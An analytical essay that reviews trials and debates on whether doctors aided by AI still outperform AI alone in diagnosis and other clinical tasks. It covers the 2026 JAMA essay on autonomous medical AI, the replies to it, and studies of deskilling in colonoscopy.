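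In diagnosis from written cases, there may never have been a period when doctors could improve on a model that had overtaken them. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 already outscored both the unaided doctors and the doctors who used it, and no later trial has shown a team ahead of a model that was better than the doctors. But the doctors in that trial had little practice with language models, while the best centaurs had spent years learning to use chess engines. A team might also do better if doctors and AI worked together differently. In a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, pooled input from physicians helped AI models rank the possible diagnoses in complex cases. This suggests that doctors as a group still knew something useful that the models had missed, though it doesn't show what one doctor would add.

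### Crossings of the expert level

A team's lead over AI alone could also come and go before anyone recorded it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews how fast AI has caught up with experts. It counts a "crossing" when an AI reaches or passes a documented human score on a bounded, clearly specified task. It gives most weight to tests that outsiders graded or audited, or that used new problems.

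Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in about one to two years. One of their examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When researchers published it in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%. Within about a year, models had passed the experts. Another example is the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, a Google DeepMind AI scored 28 points out of 42 after experts had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, another DeepMind system scored 35 within the normal time limit, working from the problems as originally worded.

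That estimate covers only the tasks on which AI succeeded. If AI passes the experts on three tasks within two years and makes slow progress on seven others, the average time for the three is a poor basis for predicting progress on a new task. The starting point is also partly arbitrary, because people tend to build new tests around questions that current models can't answer. And some of the evidence comes from companies testing their own products. In a Microsoft study of diagnosis, an AI system scored at least 80% and doctors 20%, but the doctors were generalists who couldn't use a search engine or consult a colleague.

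More importantly, a crossing gives only the first of the two dates. The second is when teams stopped beating AI, and the paper has no data on that for any of these tasks. It relies instead on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers experiments that mostly used older and simpler systems.

The "uneven frontier" in the title refers to work that people still did better than AI, such as long projects, unfamiliar problems and physical tasks. In one comparison, AI agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. The date of a crossing can therefore depend on how much time people get, as correspondence chess also suggests. Margondai and colleagues warn that several of these human advantages shrank or disappeared while the paper was being written.

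### The delay before publication

Journals are often too slow to follow changes that take a year or two. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Goh and colleagues tested it with doctors late that year and published their diagnostic trial in October 2024. Everett and colleagues posted a preprint of their GPT-4 trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, in June 2025 and published the journal version in March 2026, three years after the model's release. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* includes in its comparison table papers published in 2026 that tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which their developers have all since replaced.

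The delay isn't always this long. Bentegeac and colleagues published their kidney trial less than a year after GPT-5's release, and the doctors in the NOHARM trial used GPT-5.4. Neither trial showed a team ahead of the best AI working alone, so there is no sign in the recent evidence that teams have regained their lead and publication delays have hidden it.

Newer models could widen or narrow the gap between the AI and the team. A more accurate AI leaves the doctor less to correct, but its better advice also improves the doctor's answers. Doctors may also accept more of that advice as they get used to the technology. The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that a better way of working together can also narrow the gap.

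Familiarity with language models may not be enough to help people gain more from them. In the kidney trial, participants who often used language models didn't gain detectably more from GPT-5 than participants who had never used them, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

A narrower gap between the team and the AI alone also doesn't show that doctors are contributing more, since a doctor who accepted every answer would close it. For the team to outperform the AI, people would have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones faster than the AI reduces its errors.

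### The case for autonomous AI in medicine

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five kinds of mental work: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic diseases. Their paper, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, was partly a response to the physician Robert Wachter, who had argued that AI-only care would be medicine's "economy class" and that the best care would come from doctors aided by AI.

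Emanuel and his co-authors conclude that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. They infer this from pooled studies in a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that teams did worse on average than the AI alone when the AI was better than the humans. Emanuel simplified the reasoning for Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, saying that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one.

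That is the override condition, and it is a sound warning about doctors who freely overrule a very accurate AI. But the review's average doesn't hold for every team. In chess and stock control, people improved on an AI that was better than they were, and some medical teams have too. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinicians and the AI in Peng Liu and colleagues' analysis of 52 clinical studies, which the essay also cites. That doesn't mean that every other team did worse than the AI.

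The essay also treats old evidence inconsistently. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay dismisses a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay bases its inference about teams on a review in which most of the AI systems were even older. The inference may carry over to newer models, since the arithmetic of overrides is the same for any AI, but the size of the average loss may differ.

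The essay's evidence that AI beats doctors comes mostly from written cases and simulated patients. In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine doctors, who saw only 302 of those cases. The essay acknowledges that doctors matched or beat the AI in a smaller number of studies.

#### Radiology and the 2030 forecast

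The essay makes an exception for radiology. It says collaboration works best there because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. This follows from the essay's reasoning and fits much of the evidence, but radiology tasks differ widely, and even on chest X-rays the AI's lead varied by finding. The exception may also partly reflect better evidence, because researchers have tested imaging AI on tens of thousands of real patients, and such trials can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in written cases.

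The authors forecast that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". A few workflows would be enough to meet the forecast of "some". In 2025, US regulators cleared UpDoc, which gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin dosing instructions within limits that a clinician sets. "Many" is much less certain, because hospitals would also need rules on liability and a way to get paid for care without a clinician.

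The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* recalls an earlier forecast, by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that AI would replace radiologists. Instead, the number of US medical students choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. This failed forecast is a reason for caution in predicting when hospitals will replace staff, but it doesn't show when staff will stop improving on the AI's accuracy, which could happen long before their jobs disappear.

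Two of the authors could profit if the forecast comes true. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That is a good reason to check which studies they chose and how they interpreted them.

### Three replies

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* objects that the essay relies on measures such as correct diagnoses and adherence to guidelines, which don't always lead to better health. Ranji points to the Nairobi trial, in which AI improved the recorded decisions but didn't clearly reduce treatment failures.

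Ranji is right that better performance on written cases is not enough to justify removing doctors. The Nairobi trial is a weaker example than he suggests, because it had no AI-alone arm and its results did not rule out a modest benefit. His standard also applies to human oversight, and none of the trials described so far shows that patients do better when a doctor reviews the decisions of a more accurate AI.

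The American Medical Association (AMA) replied that doctors have to stay "in the loop". Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, and hospitals should take patients' trust and preferences seriously. The AMA also published a framework that lists clinical judgment among doctors' enduring responsibilities. But neither patients' preferences nor the framework is evidence that doctors' judgment improves on the AI's.

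Whyte's objections to the studies themselves are better. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he notes that many were simulations, some were not blinded and not all supported the essay's conclusion. He also cites research published in February 2026, in which most patients couldn't communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' knowledge. This is good evidence against leaving patients alone with a chatbot, but weaker evidence for giving doctors the final say, because a nurse could help the patient describe the problem and the AI could still make the diagnosis. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four. That is a fair reason to expect progress, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

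The oncologist Vinay Prasad finds the essay's main claim plausible and thinks doctors shouldn't be upset by it. He accepts that the authors have financial interests but says the same is true of most *JAMA* essays that recommend drugs or devices. He is right that these interests don't refute the argument, but being common doesn't make them irrelevant. His main complaint is that arguing about what AI might do is less useful than debating what doctors should do tomorrow. That may be true for someone treating patients, but a medical school has to decide now what to teach students who will qualify around 2030.

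### Loss of skill

The human contribution could also shrink because people get worse at the work, even if the AI never improves. Doctors who rely on an AI and lose practice may miss errors they would once have caught. The *JAMA* essay predicts that this will widen the gap between doctors and AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-spotting AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

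In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before their clinics introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the AI caused the drop. The study had no group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could have caused it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They didn't know why 37% of the patients were having the examination and, as Margondai and colleagues note, didn't report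 how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. Critics also point out that this fall wasn't statistically significant, but the objection is weak because the main measure fell by almost the same proportion. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed level, but there were too few to rule out a substantial change in either direction.

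Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have looked less carefully when the AI was off because they were used to it pointing things out. Concentrating better could reverse such a lapse in attention more easily than it could restore a lost skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such drop in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

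| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a small rise. The AI had not measurably helped them, so they had less reason to depend on it. Inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same as before. Some of these doctors performed only a few examinations in the last phase. This study also had no group that never used AI, and its phases always came in the same order.

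Loss of skill is a real possibility, but the two studies support it only weakly. They also measured what doctors did without AI, so learning whether a loss of skill harms a team would require checking whether long-term users catch fewer of the AI's mistakes while it is running. The essay therefore has little basis for treating loss of skill as a predictable part of the decline.

### What could slow the decline

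People may remain useful for longer if they can get information that the AI lacks, but conversation alone is unlikely to preserve this advantage. In 159 simulated consultations that the *JAMA* essay cites, physicians rated Google's AI favourably for drawing out patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. Examining patients and checking whether their records are true are harder to replace. A reader of Prasad's post argues that written cases don't test this checking because somebody has already removed the mistakes. The reader cites an experiment in which language models repeated or elaborated on a planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. In a real clinic, a doctor who knows that the patient never had the listed operation could correct an error that medical knowledge alone would not reveal.

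Changing conditions could also restore the human-AI team's lead over AI alone. An AI's accuracy may fall when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients. If it falls below A*, human review becomes useful again until someone updates the system. That depends on people noticing the change and still having the skill to respond. Emanuel similarly argues that hospitals would need doctors who can work without AI during power failures and cyberattacks.

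Better routing could prolong the human contribution the most, because people who judge only the cases on which they do better than the AI can improve the team's accuracy long after they have become less accurate overall. Their contribution would still shrink as the AI improved and they received fewer cases. If people handled one case in ten and were five percentage points more accurate than the AI on those cases, they would raise overall accuracy by only half a point. With an AI that is right about 95% of the time, a trial would need roughly 30,000 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting that gain.
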